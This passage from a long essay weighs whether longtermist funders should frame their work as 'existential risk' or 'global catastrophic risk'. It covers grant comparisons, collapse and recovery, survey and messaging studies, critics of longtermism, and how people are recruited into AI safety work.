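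*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to real grantmakers. Anyone who spends all their longtermist money on preventing extinction implicitly assumes that the chance of a dollar averting extinction is greater than the chance of it averting a smaller catastrophe, multiplied by the damage that catastrophe would do to humanity's long-term prospects. Longtermism alone therefore doesn't favour grant B. Two people who care equally about the distant future can disagree about the grants because they disagree about what happens after a collapse.

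### Whether survivors would recover

In the comments under Barnes's post, the forum user titotal suggested that catastrophes with survivors could be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. Another user, Pablo, replied that the right comparison is with existential catastrophe. A virus that spared only people in extremely remote places might still destroy humanity's potential.

titotal asked how. The survivors would still be able to read, and the virus would reduce other dangers, since it would end climate change, leave few people able to maintain nuclear weapons and make advanced AI less likely. Pablo answered that a species of a few thousand people would face different threats, and that what matters is the total risk it runs before it has fully recovered. He also mentioned the Great Filter, the idea that some step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation is extremely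 hard to get past. Nobody knows which step it is, so a collapse might put humanity back on the wrong side of it.

Applied to the two grants, titotal's claim about likelihood is a reason to choose A, but his confidence in recovery is a reason for a longtermist to choose B. Pablo was defending a concern with existential catastrophe, but his doubts about recovery would favour A if they extended to milder disasters. That depends on the number of survivors. He was thinking of a few thousand, while grant A's catastrophe leaves 4 billion.

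In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez estimates how the risk of extinction depends on the number of survivors. If half the population died without damage to infrastructure or the climate, she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would go extinct as a direct result within about a generation. Even if civilisation collapsed, leftover supplies would give people time to learn to farm, hunt and gather, and tens of millions could live that way indefinitely. She thinks extinction would still be very unlikely if 90% of people died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

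Rodriguez's reasoning relies on survivors living in scattered groups that would not all fail together. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that the chance is higher if the same misfortunes hit many groups at once. She also considers the Franklin expedition, whose men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But she estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their food.

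These estimates cover only the direct route to extinction. Rodriguez sets aside permanent stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe, any of which could count as a failure to recover in the two-grant example. She gives good reason to think that grant A's survivors would live on, but much less reason to put the chance of failing to recover below 10%.

The forum user Arepo thinks longtermists should ask whether humanity will eventually secure a long future, rather than whether it would fully recover from a catastrophe. Arepo equates a long future with settling other star systems, and humanity might collapse and rebuild several times before then. The models in Arepo's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* assign a probability to each move between stages of development, from bare survival through industry to a "time of perils", when people have the means to wreck their own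 civilisation. In the simplest model, these probabilities are the same for every civilisation. In another, the chances of advancing fall with each collapse because earlier civilisations have used up the most accessible resources. The first successor would probably still have coal, but later ones might have no fossil fuels worth extracting, and phosphorus reserves would probably run out by the second or third.

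This changes what the 10% threshold means. Suppose survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, but the rebuilt civilisation is a tenth less likely than ours to reach a long future. The catastrophe then reduces humanity's prospects by 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), which is enough to make A the better grant for a longtermist. Arepo guesses that on some plausible assumptions, a catastrophe with survivors would reduce humanity's prospects nearly as much as extinction would.

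In the models, catastrophes with the same death toll can also differ in how much they harm later civilisations, because a nuclear war destroys materials those civilisations could have used, while a pandemic leaves them behind. Shulman and Thornley expected a strong longtermist to move money away from preventing nuclear war, but the loss of these materials is a reason not to. However, the probabilities in the models are guesses, and Arepo acknowledges that the models represent AI crudely and leave out changes in people's values after a collapse.

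### How much future there is to save

Barnes's objections to the GCR framing rest on the assumption that preventing extinction protects an enormous future. Vasco Grilo disputed this in a January 2026 reply. He thinks people who avoid extinction in one period are much more likely to go extinct soon afterwards than to reach an astronomically valuable future. According to Arepo, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly thinks the expected value of longtermist scenarios may be quite low, though one might still care a good deal about the next few generations. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* describes Thorstad's position as the claim that the chance of reaching an astronomically large and stable future may be too low to justify what people would give up for it now.

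If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about ten more centuries. At 10 billion births a century, that is 100 billion future lives instead of a trillion or more. If survivors were certain to recover, grant B would still beat grant A, but by less than 3 to 1, and a 7% chance that they never recover would put grant A ahead. The expected number of future lives is astronomical only if the risk falls close to zero at some point and stays there. Longtermists who believe in a time of perils think that it will, and their case for favouring extinction prevention so strongly depends on that forecast as well as on the moral claim that future people matter.

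Arepo therefore welcomed the shift that Barnes regretted, if it was happening at all. He thought longtermists had concentrated on extinction and ignored the long-term damage that smaller catastrophes could do, and that a broader label might correct this. He also complained that Barnes left out people who care about the next few generations and expect a modest future. Such people would take both grants seriously.

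### Trajectory change

Barnes's other main objection concerns longtermist work that has little to do with catastrophes, such as trajectory changes, institutional reform, saving money for later and research on priorities. Arepo agreed that longtermists had neglected trajectory changes, and had little justification for this beyond the difficulty of thinking about them.

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays released two years after Barnes wrote, makes a sustained case for such work. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways to improve the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near term, and "Flourishing" means improving the future that people get if they do survive. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product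 of two numbers:

expected value ≈ S × F

Here S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is how good the future would then be, as a share of the best feasible one. MacAskill gives an example with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Removing the whole risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Raising F to 100% without changing S would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

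The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which no funder can do. For small changes from the same starting point, one percentage point of F is worth eight of S, so trajectory work is the better investment only if a dollar moves F by more than an eighth as much as it moves S. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a dollar moves either one. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

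His conclusion also depends on F being low. If a world without today's worst problems were already 90% as good as the best feasible future, and humanity could expect to reach it, then removing the risk to survival would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. Forethought argues that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, and that even the utopias people usually imagine miss almost all of the value that is possible. A funder has to accept a good deal of moral philosophy to base its grants on this comparison, whereas almost everyone already wants to survive.

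MacAskill accepts that obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, but how much those people benefit varies between projects. He suggests, for example, trying to stop a small group from using advanced AI to gain too much power, and improving decisions about how people govern space. Stopping such a group would benefit people alive now, who might otherwise live under its rule. Better decisions about space may matter enormously to a longtermist but offer people alive now very little.

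*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* identifies this kind of work as a plausible case where longtermism is necessary. Longtermism alone isn't sufficient, because a funder must also be able to predict the effects of its actions and expect them to last. The post suggests that as proposals become more specific, many will look like things other people already support, such as stronger institutions, though some will probably still need a longtermist justification. Forethought responds to the worry about lasting effects by arguing that several plausible near-term events would persistently and predictably influence the value of the future.

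### Future suffering and digital minds

The two-grant example assumed that future lives would be good on balance. Barnes objects that reducing catastrophic risks could do harm if the future contains more suffering than happiness, for instance because factory farming continues indefinitely. Longtermists also worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If the trillion future lives were as bad as the example took them to be good, grant B would do as much harm as the loss of about 10 million lives. Grant A would still be beneficial if recovery were certain, since the same bad future would follow either way. But even a 0.4% chance that the survivors died out would cancel A's benefit, because their extinction would prevent that future's suffering.

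Barnes notes that people can worry about this without holding unusual ethical views. Grilo replied that the same objection applies to preventing extinction, and he is right. The objection is a reason to think about what kind of future survival would bring, but it doesn't favour existential risk over global catastrophic risk as a label. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* pointed out that longtermism can also remove such doubts, since people who think animal suffering makes the near future bad on balance may still want to prevent extinction if they expect the long-term future to be extremely good.

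A longtermist may put a lot of money into preventing future suffering, which MacAskill says could be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much people can do about it. Someone who counts only present people gives no weight to suffering centuries from now. They can support work against cruelty to people today, but not on the grounds that it might have lasting effects.

If digital minds come to exist in vast numbers, how people treat them could determine much of the value of the future, and MacAskill lists their rights among the promising areas for trajectory work. A strict present-people view gives them no weight, because as far as anyone knows none exist yet. A donor who counts everyone likely to exist in the next few decades could care about them a great deal, but most definitions of a GCR leave digital minds out.

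Zabel, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had favoured talking about the risks directly, treats this as a limit of that approach. She can imagine that the wellbeing of digital minds will come to seem more important than reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and that the two goals will conflict. She doesn't say how, but confining or altering an AI system to keep people safe might seriously harm it if it were conscious. Someone who joined the field only to prevent human deaths would have little reason to consider that harm. Zabel thinks such people are less helpful, other things equal, than people who share the broader values, but she doesn't think this outweighs the case for recruiting them.

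### Saving for later and research on priorities

Barnes mentions "patient philanthropy", the practice of investing money so that later donors can spend more, without arguing for it. The attraction for a longtermist is that at a real return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century, and later donors may know much more about how to use it. If a life in 2126 counts as much as a life now, the money may well do more good then. On a present-people view, waiting ten years might be sensible, but almost nobody alive today would benefit from money spent in a hundred years.

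Longtermists who think most of the danger will come in the next few decades have the same reason to spend now as people worried about their own children, because a fund that pays out in 2126 would be too late to help. The two framings differ most when the danger is far off or the best opportunities haven't yet appeared. A funder that uses the GCR label can still save for later pandemics, but a portfolio that spends nothing for decades would be hard to explain.

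Research on priorities examines which problems deserve resources. MacAskill's figures illustrate why a longtermist would fund it. If the chance of survival is 99% and a surviving civilisation achieves only 1% of what is possible, the shortfall in flourishing is 9,801 times as large as the risk to survival, compared with 36 times on his main illustration. Better estimates of those two numbers could redirect an entire budget. A present-people view can also justify such research, for example to compare AI safety with malaria nets, but the results must come soon enough to help people now alive. The results are also less likely to change the decisions of a funder that has already limited its portfolio to catastrophes.

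Barnes feels that the change of label was somewhat deceptive, and he also worries about what happens if the reasons for the work fail. Suppose preventing catastrophes is the best use of money only if longtermism is true, and longtermism turns out to be false. An altruist who had compared causes impartially should then move to global health or animal welfare. Barnes expects that someone who went straight into a career in pandemic prevention would stay in it. His argument depends on the claim that this work needs longtermism to justify it, which Moss and Greenblatt both rejected in their replies to him. But a person recruited for a single cause could also miss other errors, such as an estimate of biological risk that was ten times too high.

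Greenblatt was unsure about the new framing for a different reason. He wanted to keep the ideas that the future might be extremely strange and that this could be the most important century in a longer history, and he thought a focus on catastrophes might crowd them out. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* made a similar claim about AI safety. The work does not logically require longtermism, but in the commenter's experience, most people who think clearly about how wild the future could be are longtermists, and this thinking often improves their work. This is one person's impression, and people who think this way may just be more likely to become longtermists.

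### Where the framings agree

Suppose a third grant takes 0.006 percentage points off the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. In expectation it saves 480,000 people alive today, more than grant A. If there would be a trillion future people, it is worth about 60 million lives, six times as much as grant B. A donor who counts only living people and a longtermist who expects a good future would both choose it over the other two.

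Such grants exist only if the work is effective enough. They are most likely to be in AI safety if Linch is right that an AI catastrophe would kill either almost everyone or almost no one, because preventing a global catastrophe from AI would then differ little from preventing extinction. The framings also overlap on pandemic prevention, because early detection, safer laboratories and faster vaccines can stop an outbreak before anyone knows whether it would have killed a million people or nearly everybody. They diverge over measures aimed at one end of that range, such as refuges for the few survivors of the worst cases.

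Uncertainty also makes longtermists' choices more like everyone else's. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* summarises an argument by Askell and Neth that even people who value the distant future as much as the present may act much as if they didn't. The effects of most actions fade over time, and those that last become harder to predict. A longtermist who can't tell which of two projects will help people in the year 3000 may reasonably choose the one that prevents more deaths this century.

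The post's author nevertheless accepts Max Nadeau's point that longtermism clearly affects how a funder such as Open Philanthropy divides its money between existential risks and lesser catastrophes. Another commenter expects the overlap to last perhaps a few decades. Governments and other institutions have yet to take many cheap precautions that would benefit people alive today. Once they do, longtermists will have to turn to work that others have little reason to fund, such as making sure that the future is large and that people don't spread wild-animal suffering to other planets.

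## How the public and critics respond to the labels

Effective altruists argued for years about whether to talk to outsiders about longtermism, existential risk or only particular dangers such as pandemics. They had little data until November 2024, when Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies. Respondents liked longtermism least of the ideas compared and liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well. These results favour the label that funders had already chosen. It is less clear whether respondents disliked the word "longtermism", the idea behind it, or the way the survey described it.

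### Three pilot studies

The first study tested how much the description of a cause matters. About 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each one, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". For each cause, each person saw either a moderate or a controversial description, chosen at random, so about 700 people rated each version. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction.

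Respondents generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for factory farming and for digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems might be conscious), but there was no clear difference for pandemics, even though the controversial description warned of man-made diseases that could destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities suspects that COVID-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist. Some of the paired descriptions differed in substance as well as tone. The controversial one for farm animals proposed to end factory farming and campaign against eating animal products, which respondents may simply have disagreed with.

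The second study, by Rethink Priorities, tested the terms separately from the ideas they describe. It divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups of roughly 700. One group rated terms such as "longtermism" with no explanation, another rated descriptions without the terms, and the third saw both. When people rated the terms alone, "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "longtermism" scored particularly badly.

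Many people gave neutral ratings to unexplained terms, probably because they didn't know what the terms meant. Adding a description raised the ratings of most of the obscure terms, but longtermism still did badly. Its description gave the usual definition and added that the future in question was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People rated this description poorly even when it appeared without the word "longtermism", so a better name for the same view might not have helped much.

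In the third study, about 1,200 UK adults saw names and descriptions together. David Moss, who manages the survey team at Rethink Priorities, gave some of the averages in a comment:

| Idea | Average score out of 7 | Share of people expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

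The 78% is an estimate of how often someone would score AI safety higher than longtermism, where 50% would mean no overall difference. It is not the share of people who dislike longtermism. A person who gives AI safety 6 and longtermism 5 counts as much as one who gives them 7 and 1. Longtermism's average is above the neutral midpoint of 4, so respondents mildly liked it on the whole, though they liked everything else they rated more.

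Respondents also chose the topic they would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. People liked pandemic preparedness, but it did relatively poorly on this question, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

### Limits of the pilots

Rethink Priorities weighted its samples to match the national populations, but it asked readers not to rely heavily on the results. The samples were only large enough to detect fairly big differences, and each idea had just one description. A hopeful message about what humanity could become might do much better than an abstract statement about moral priorities. A psychologist who commented on Alexander's post in 2022 guessed that many people, including religious believers, would prefer such a message to alarm about risk, but the pilots did not test this.

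The studies also did not test longtermism and global catastrophic risk reduction as two names for the same thing. In the second study, "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" shared a description that listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technology. Longtermism was described by a moral claim with no examples. Respondents may have preferred the concrete list to the abstract claim, whatever they thought about future generations. A funder choosing a name for its portfolio would learn more by showing people the same list of grants under each label.

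Each respondent also rated several ideas and could compare them, whereas someone who visits a funder's website normally sees only one label. Moss acknowledged that estimating how many people each label would attract requires a design in which each person sees only one.

People can also consider a cause important without strongly supporting donations to it. In Pulse, a later survey of about 5,600 US adults, Rethink Priorities asked half the sample how important ten causes were and the other half whether they supported donors giving to them. Nuclear weapons scored 8.3 out of 10 for importance, among the top four, but tied with AI risk for the lowest support for donations. That support still averaged 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is mildly in favour. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any way for a donor to reduce nuclear risk. If so, a label that makes a danger sound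 important may not bring in money unless people also believe that money would help.

An undated pilot gives more reason to think the idea of longtermism is part of the problem. In *Longtermism summary*, a Rethink Priorities researcher who signs as DM reports showing people two arguments. One was that we have a special obligation to people who are alive and in need today, and the other was that influencing the future thousands or millions of years from now is much more important than anything else. On average, respondents agreed with the first, while their answers to the second centred on the midpoint. DM thinks they may not have known what to make of the second argument. It was also a statement of strong longtermism, and a milder version might have won more agreement.

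The same pilot also measured doubt that anyone can usefully influence the distant future. Both this doubt and a preference for helping living people predicted opposition to longtermist policies. Two of the four policy questions asked about spending more to reduce "threats that may destroy humanity", and one of these weighed that spending against schools and hospitals. Rethink Priorities therefore treated preventing extinction as a longtermist preference, although it would also benefit living people. Respondents who put living people first may also have seen preventing extinction as longtermist. If so, funders who change the label would also need to explain why the danger is near.

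### What funders could have known in 2023

Funders changed their labels before this evidence was public. *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the funding proposal for the pilots, said that the debate had rested largely on speculation. Moss wrote in the comments that his team had privately run narrower tests, such as comparing advertisements for one organisation, but nothing this broad. Many organisations were somewhat interested in the answer, but none enough to pay for it alone. Open Philanthropy later gave the rest of the money.

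The funders may still have had unpublished evidence. The proposal lists Open Philanthropy and Longview among the team's clients, and tests of names for organisations and projects among the team's past work. More than 80% of the team's projects were private commissions. Either funder could easily have tested its new label, but none of this shows that either did.

MacAskill had also cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in his 2022 reply to Alexander. Among terms for risk, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done best, some way ahead of "existential risk". The success of "long-term risk" suggests that mentioning the long term does not by itself put people off. MacAskill concluded that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from the educated public. A commenter disagreed because the messages MacAskill quoted as the most successful were mostly about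 risk, and asked to see the data.

Intuition would have been an unreliable substitute for testing the labels. Rethink Priorities posted six questions about the results of its pilots on the prediction market Manifold, and traders gave the wrong answer a probability of between 62% and 72% on four of them. For instance, they wrongly expected British respondents to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety.

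The traders correctly predicted that Americans would like the term "existential risk reduction" more than "longtermism", so a funder who guessed in 2023 that "longtermism" was unattractive would have been correct. Their main error was underestimating how much people like work on AI safety and catastrophes. But six questions are a small sample, and Rethink Priorities chose them after seeing the results, including only statistically significant differences.

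The team has since tested slogans for effective altruism. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 1,453 US adults, slogans containing "doing good better", the title of an earlier book by MacAskill, attracted less support and curiosity than the alternatives. A second survey of 1,006 people compared the phrase with "doing the most good" in otherwise identical slogans and got the same result. Neither survey included the terms "longtermism" or "global catastrophic risks". The team planned to compare AI with effective altruism next.

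### Whether nearer harms would do better

A funder could also avoid both labels and talk about harms that people already notice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for people who want public pressure for AI regulation. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act.

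Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to what most people would picture as a global catastrophe, did moderately well.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unrelated to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Their method also produces only relative scores, so one theme would come last even if every message, or none, would persuade people to sign a petition.

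These results are compatible with the British pilot, in which AI safety ranked first. Rethink Priorities asked how much people liked work that reduces a danger, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make them act. Someone can approve of preventing an AI catastrophe and still be more likely to contact a politician about jobs. Neither "longtermism" nor "global catastrophic risks" was among the messages, so the test can't show which is the better name for a portfolio.

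Naming nearer harms probably works better for a petition, but a funder's label also has to describe its grants, and money for detecting new pathogens will not protect anyone's job from automation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that regulation prompted by nearer harms can also reduce catastrophic risks. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that governments might only set age limits for chatbots.

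Communicators may not have to choose between near and distant harms. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Elsey and Moss (2025) report how Americans responded to statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. A statement about harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy averaged 1.4, and one about severe dangers from AI averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. A version of the bias and privacy statement that included a dismissal of more speculative dangers averaged only 1.0. Most of the public does not seem to share the rivalry between specialists who work on present harms and those who work on catastrophe. A funder could therefore keep the GCR label and give familiar examples beneath it, as Rethink Priorities did in its pilots.

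### Objections to the moral view

Survey respondents reacted to only a sentence or two, whereas longtermism's published critics have read the books on it. Many of these critics' objections apply under either label.

Émile Torres, one of the most prominent critics, argued in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021 that longtermism could excuse terrible acts. If preventing extinction protects trillions of future lives, almost any means might seem justified, including policies that kill millions of people now. Defenders reply that Torres treats conditional conclusions from philosophy papers as practical advice. Longtermists themselves have warned against following expected-value calculations to extremes, and many are not utilitarians.

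In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answered one defender, Avital Balwit, by reprinting her whole essay with comments inserted. Torres also pointed out that Balwit worked at the Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom, a main target of the criticism, and so was defending her boss. Readers should know about that connection, but it doesn't affect whether her arguments are right.

On this objection, dropping longtermism would make a difference if the funder changed its reasoning as well as its vocabulary. A change in the odds of a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, but 80 if only people alive today count. A funder that counted only those people could still make bad trade-offs, but it could not treat so small a change as outweighing a massacre.

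In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary rejects more of the theory. Longtermists generally think that an additional happy person makes the world better, while many other philosophers think that creating people is morally neutral in itself. Crary thinks the question itself is empty, because it assumes that someone can add up wellbeing from a detached point of view, without considering history or social relations. In her view, a detached observer cannot understand the injustices that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against.

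Some effective altruists answer that they can evaluate social movements and use qualitative evidence. Crary replies that their method rules this out, since they still want to compare all good done anywhere on one scale. Her reply seems hasty, because a funder can learn the history of an injustice before estimating what a grant would achieve. But she is right that effective altruists often favour what they can count. The GCR label does not answer this objection, because the argument from living people's interests also relies on comparing causes by the cost of saving a life, which is the method she rejects.

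Crary objects even to a version of longtermism without its most controversial claims. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, doubts that this is a uniquely important time in history. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to improve the future, and is worth doing even if it doesn't. Crary considers this inadequate because it keeps the same approach to ethics. The funders who changed their labels in 2023 did almost the reverse of what Singer proposed, since they kept the work on extreme risks and stopped naming the philosophy.

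Several critics focus on climate change. Crary objects that longtermists consider a disaster minor, even if it kills enormous numbers of people, as long as humanity eventually recovers. She is appalled by MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* criticises him for ranking climate change and nuclear war below AI and biological weapons.

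The usual reply is that longtermists consider climate change terrible and want society to spend more on it, but they are deciding where an additional donation would do the most good, and climate work already attracts far more money than AI safety or biosecurity. Crary answers part of this. Ord says that environmental damage could destabilise politics and so make other catastrophes more likely, and she sees no reason to give a danger less attention because it is indirect. She suspects that AI ranks so high partly because it looks like a problem longtermists have the tools to solve.

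The GCR label answers this objection better, because a disaster with survivors clearly counts as a global catastrophe. But Open Philanthropy's GCR portfolio does not include climate change as a cause area, so Crary could make much the same complaint about the portfolio after the name change as before.

Crary also sees a racist strain in longtermism. She argues that because the worst effects of climate change fall disproportionately on racialised and Indigenous people, a theory that makes those effects seem less urgent is especially unjust to them. She also cites Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving a life in a rich country may matter more for humanity's future because people there are more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put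 worse-off countries first. Defenders point out that his claim applied only if all else was equal, which it isn't, since money saves far more lives in poor countries. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. A funder that changed only its label might still use that reasoning, but one that stopped counting very long-run effects would have no use for it, because it depends on them.

### Objections to money and influence

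In MacAskill's experience, early criticism of *What We Owe the Future* focused more on utilitarianism, billionaires and Elon Musk's endorsement of the book than on longtermism itself. FTX's collapse a few months later made longtermism's connection with money much more damaging. Crary reports that FTX's Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, both of which had ties to MacAskill.

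But Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow". She would object to the movement's influence even if all its donors had earned their money honestly. Large foundations receive tax advantages and use their wealth to shape public life, while voters have little say in what they do. Longtermism appeals to rich donors, she argues, because it does not challenge the economic system that enriched them, and it lets them see themselves as saviours of humanity. She names Moskovitz, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the wealthy backers of longtermist work.

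Longtermism could be true even if it flatters billionaires, and Crary accepts that many longtermists are sincere. Her complaint about accountability depends neither on their motives nor on their view of future generations. It applies equally to a foundation that buys malaria nets, and she makes similar criticisms of effective altruism as a whole. A new label can't resolve her complaint, because the same people still decide where the money goes. The label may make critics more suspicious if they think a funder chose it for its appeal. Shulman and Thornley's proposal comes closer to an answer, because elected governments would decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes and voters could remove them.

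A new name can reduce guilt by association, since someone who connects "longtermism" with Bankman-Fried or Musk may read about pandemic preparedness without thinking of either. But AI work attracts suspicion of its own. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that many people, especially on Twitter, hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a preoccupation of the technology industry or a doomsday cult. The British respondents who gave AI safety an average of 6 out of 7 two years later evidently disagreed, so hostility on social media is a poor guide to public opinion.

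## Recruitment, coalition and candour

Public surveys measure how much people like an idea, but a funder that wants to enlarge a research field needs a much smaller number of people to change careers. *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) argues that effective altruism and longtermism had become a poor way to find them. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded this kind of recruitment, whose name then included both philosophies. She wrote the piece as a retreat memo in July 2022 and published it as a personal view in June 2023, when she held most of its conclusions more strongly.

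### Zabel's argument

Many of Zabel's colleagues were drawn to effective altruism because they cared about others and liked careful reasoning. They then encountered the arguments about the far future and decided to work on reducing existential risk from AI or pandemics. They recruited other people by leading them along the same path, and this worked with a good number of them. But by 2022 most of these colleagues worried mainly about technology that might arrive soon, and Zabel no longer thought that this worry depended on accepting effective altruism or longtermism.

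Zabel's main thought experiment is a reversal test, which checks whether people favour a practice only because it is already in place. She imagines that the recruiters wake up with no memory of how they came to the field and are shown the arguments that existential risks might be imminent. She thinks they would simply try to convince people that the risks are large and close. They would probably not teach newcomers a general theory of doing good and then a theory about the distant future, because they would find this too complicated.

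She would lead with the message that a few people are doing reckless things with technology, that you and the people you love might die as a result, and that trying to stop this is noble. She thinks this message is closer to ordinary morality, and points out that many popular stories are about saving the world. Effective altruism and longtermism both ask people to go against what moves them emotionally, and some capable people find them too utilitarian or philosophical. "Longtermism" also makes people think of sustainability, which is misleading if the danger is a few years away.

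Zabel does not think the earlier recruiters were foolish. Ten years before, the risks seemed less likely to arrive soon, so more of the case for working on them depended on philosophy. She lists what had changed:

- AI systems had overtaken people in many more areas, and far more people knew it. In 2023 she added that this now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others.
- More people with credibility had argued that AI could be dangerous, and had argued it better.
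- COVID-19 made man-made pandemics easier to believe in. Respected institutions also handled it worse than many people expected, which weakened the assumption that competent experts had such things under control.
- Brexit, Trump's presidency and Russia's war on Ukraine may have accustomed people to sudden upheaval, though she marks this one "maybe".

She recommended courses, videos, retreats, organisations and one-to-one conversations focused on existential risk, AI safety or the idea that this could be the most important century. She was less sure about building institutions that depend on everyone using the same framing, such as an "Existential Risk Forum".

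Zabel also lists "anti-claims", positions she rejects but readers might attribute to her. She did not want everyone to stop recruiting through effective altruism, and proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years. She thought "longtermism" was still a useful word for the view it refers to, but that people had stretched it too far. She also accepted that reducing existential risk could conflict with effective altruists' other goals, and gave digital minds as her example. Her argument is therefore a better reason to leave longtermism out of an introductory course than to leave it out of a funder's account of how it chooses grants.

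### How people came into the field

A weakness of the reversal test is that people with no memories would not know what had worked. Zabel provides some of that evidence in the strongest counterargument she can think of. She knew relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had come in through the risk framing alone. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, and many others through the rationality community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. In 2023 she added that this seemed less true than it had a year earlier.

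In late 2020 Eli Rose, with Zabel managing the project, surveyed about 200 people for Open Philanthropy, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. The influences that scored well on every measure included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

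The team ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the answers of 329 people who were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. The table shows some of these answers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% |
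| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Ord's writing | 4% |
| MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety | 2% |
| An online introductory course in AI safety | 2% |

Bergal works on the same team, now part of Coefficient Giving. She warns that some respondents came from organisations that themselves recruit, and that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting.

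These figures support effective altruism as an entrance, but they are much weaker support for longtermism. Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about AI directly, was an influence on more than twice as many people as MacAskill, who coined the word. (MacAskill's book on longtermism came out only in August 2022, so it had little time to affect the result.)

Neither survey can show whether Zabel was right, because she was worried about people who never joined. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mostly recorded success stories and captured very little about people the movement had put off. When most recruiters work through effective altruist groups, most recruits will come from those groups, even if a different message would have brought in more. To find out, somebody would have to try both messages on similar people and count how many were working in the field a few years later.

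Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing useful work on AI safety got involved through effective altruism, whereas today people more commonly come to AI safety directly. She gives no figures, but she has collected nine career stories, which she admits she selected. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, made most of his close friends there and went through MATS to a job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Neel Nanda, whose blog post told effective altruists to skip the philosophy, had engaged with it himself. He found LessWrong at 14, spent his university years around Cambridge's effective altruism group, and took AI safety seriously as a career after a call with 80,000 Hours.

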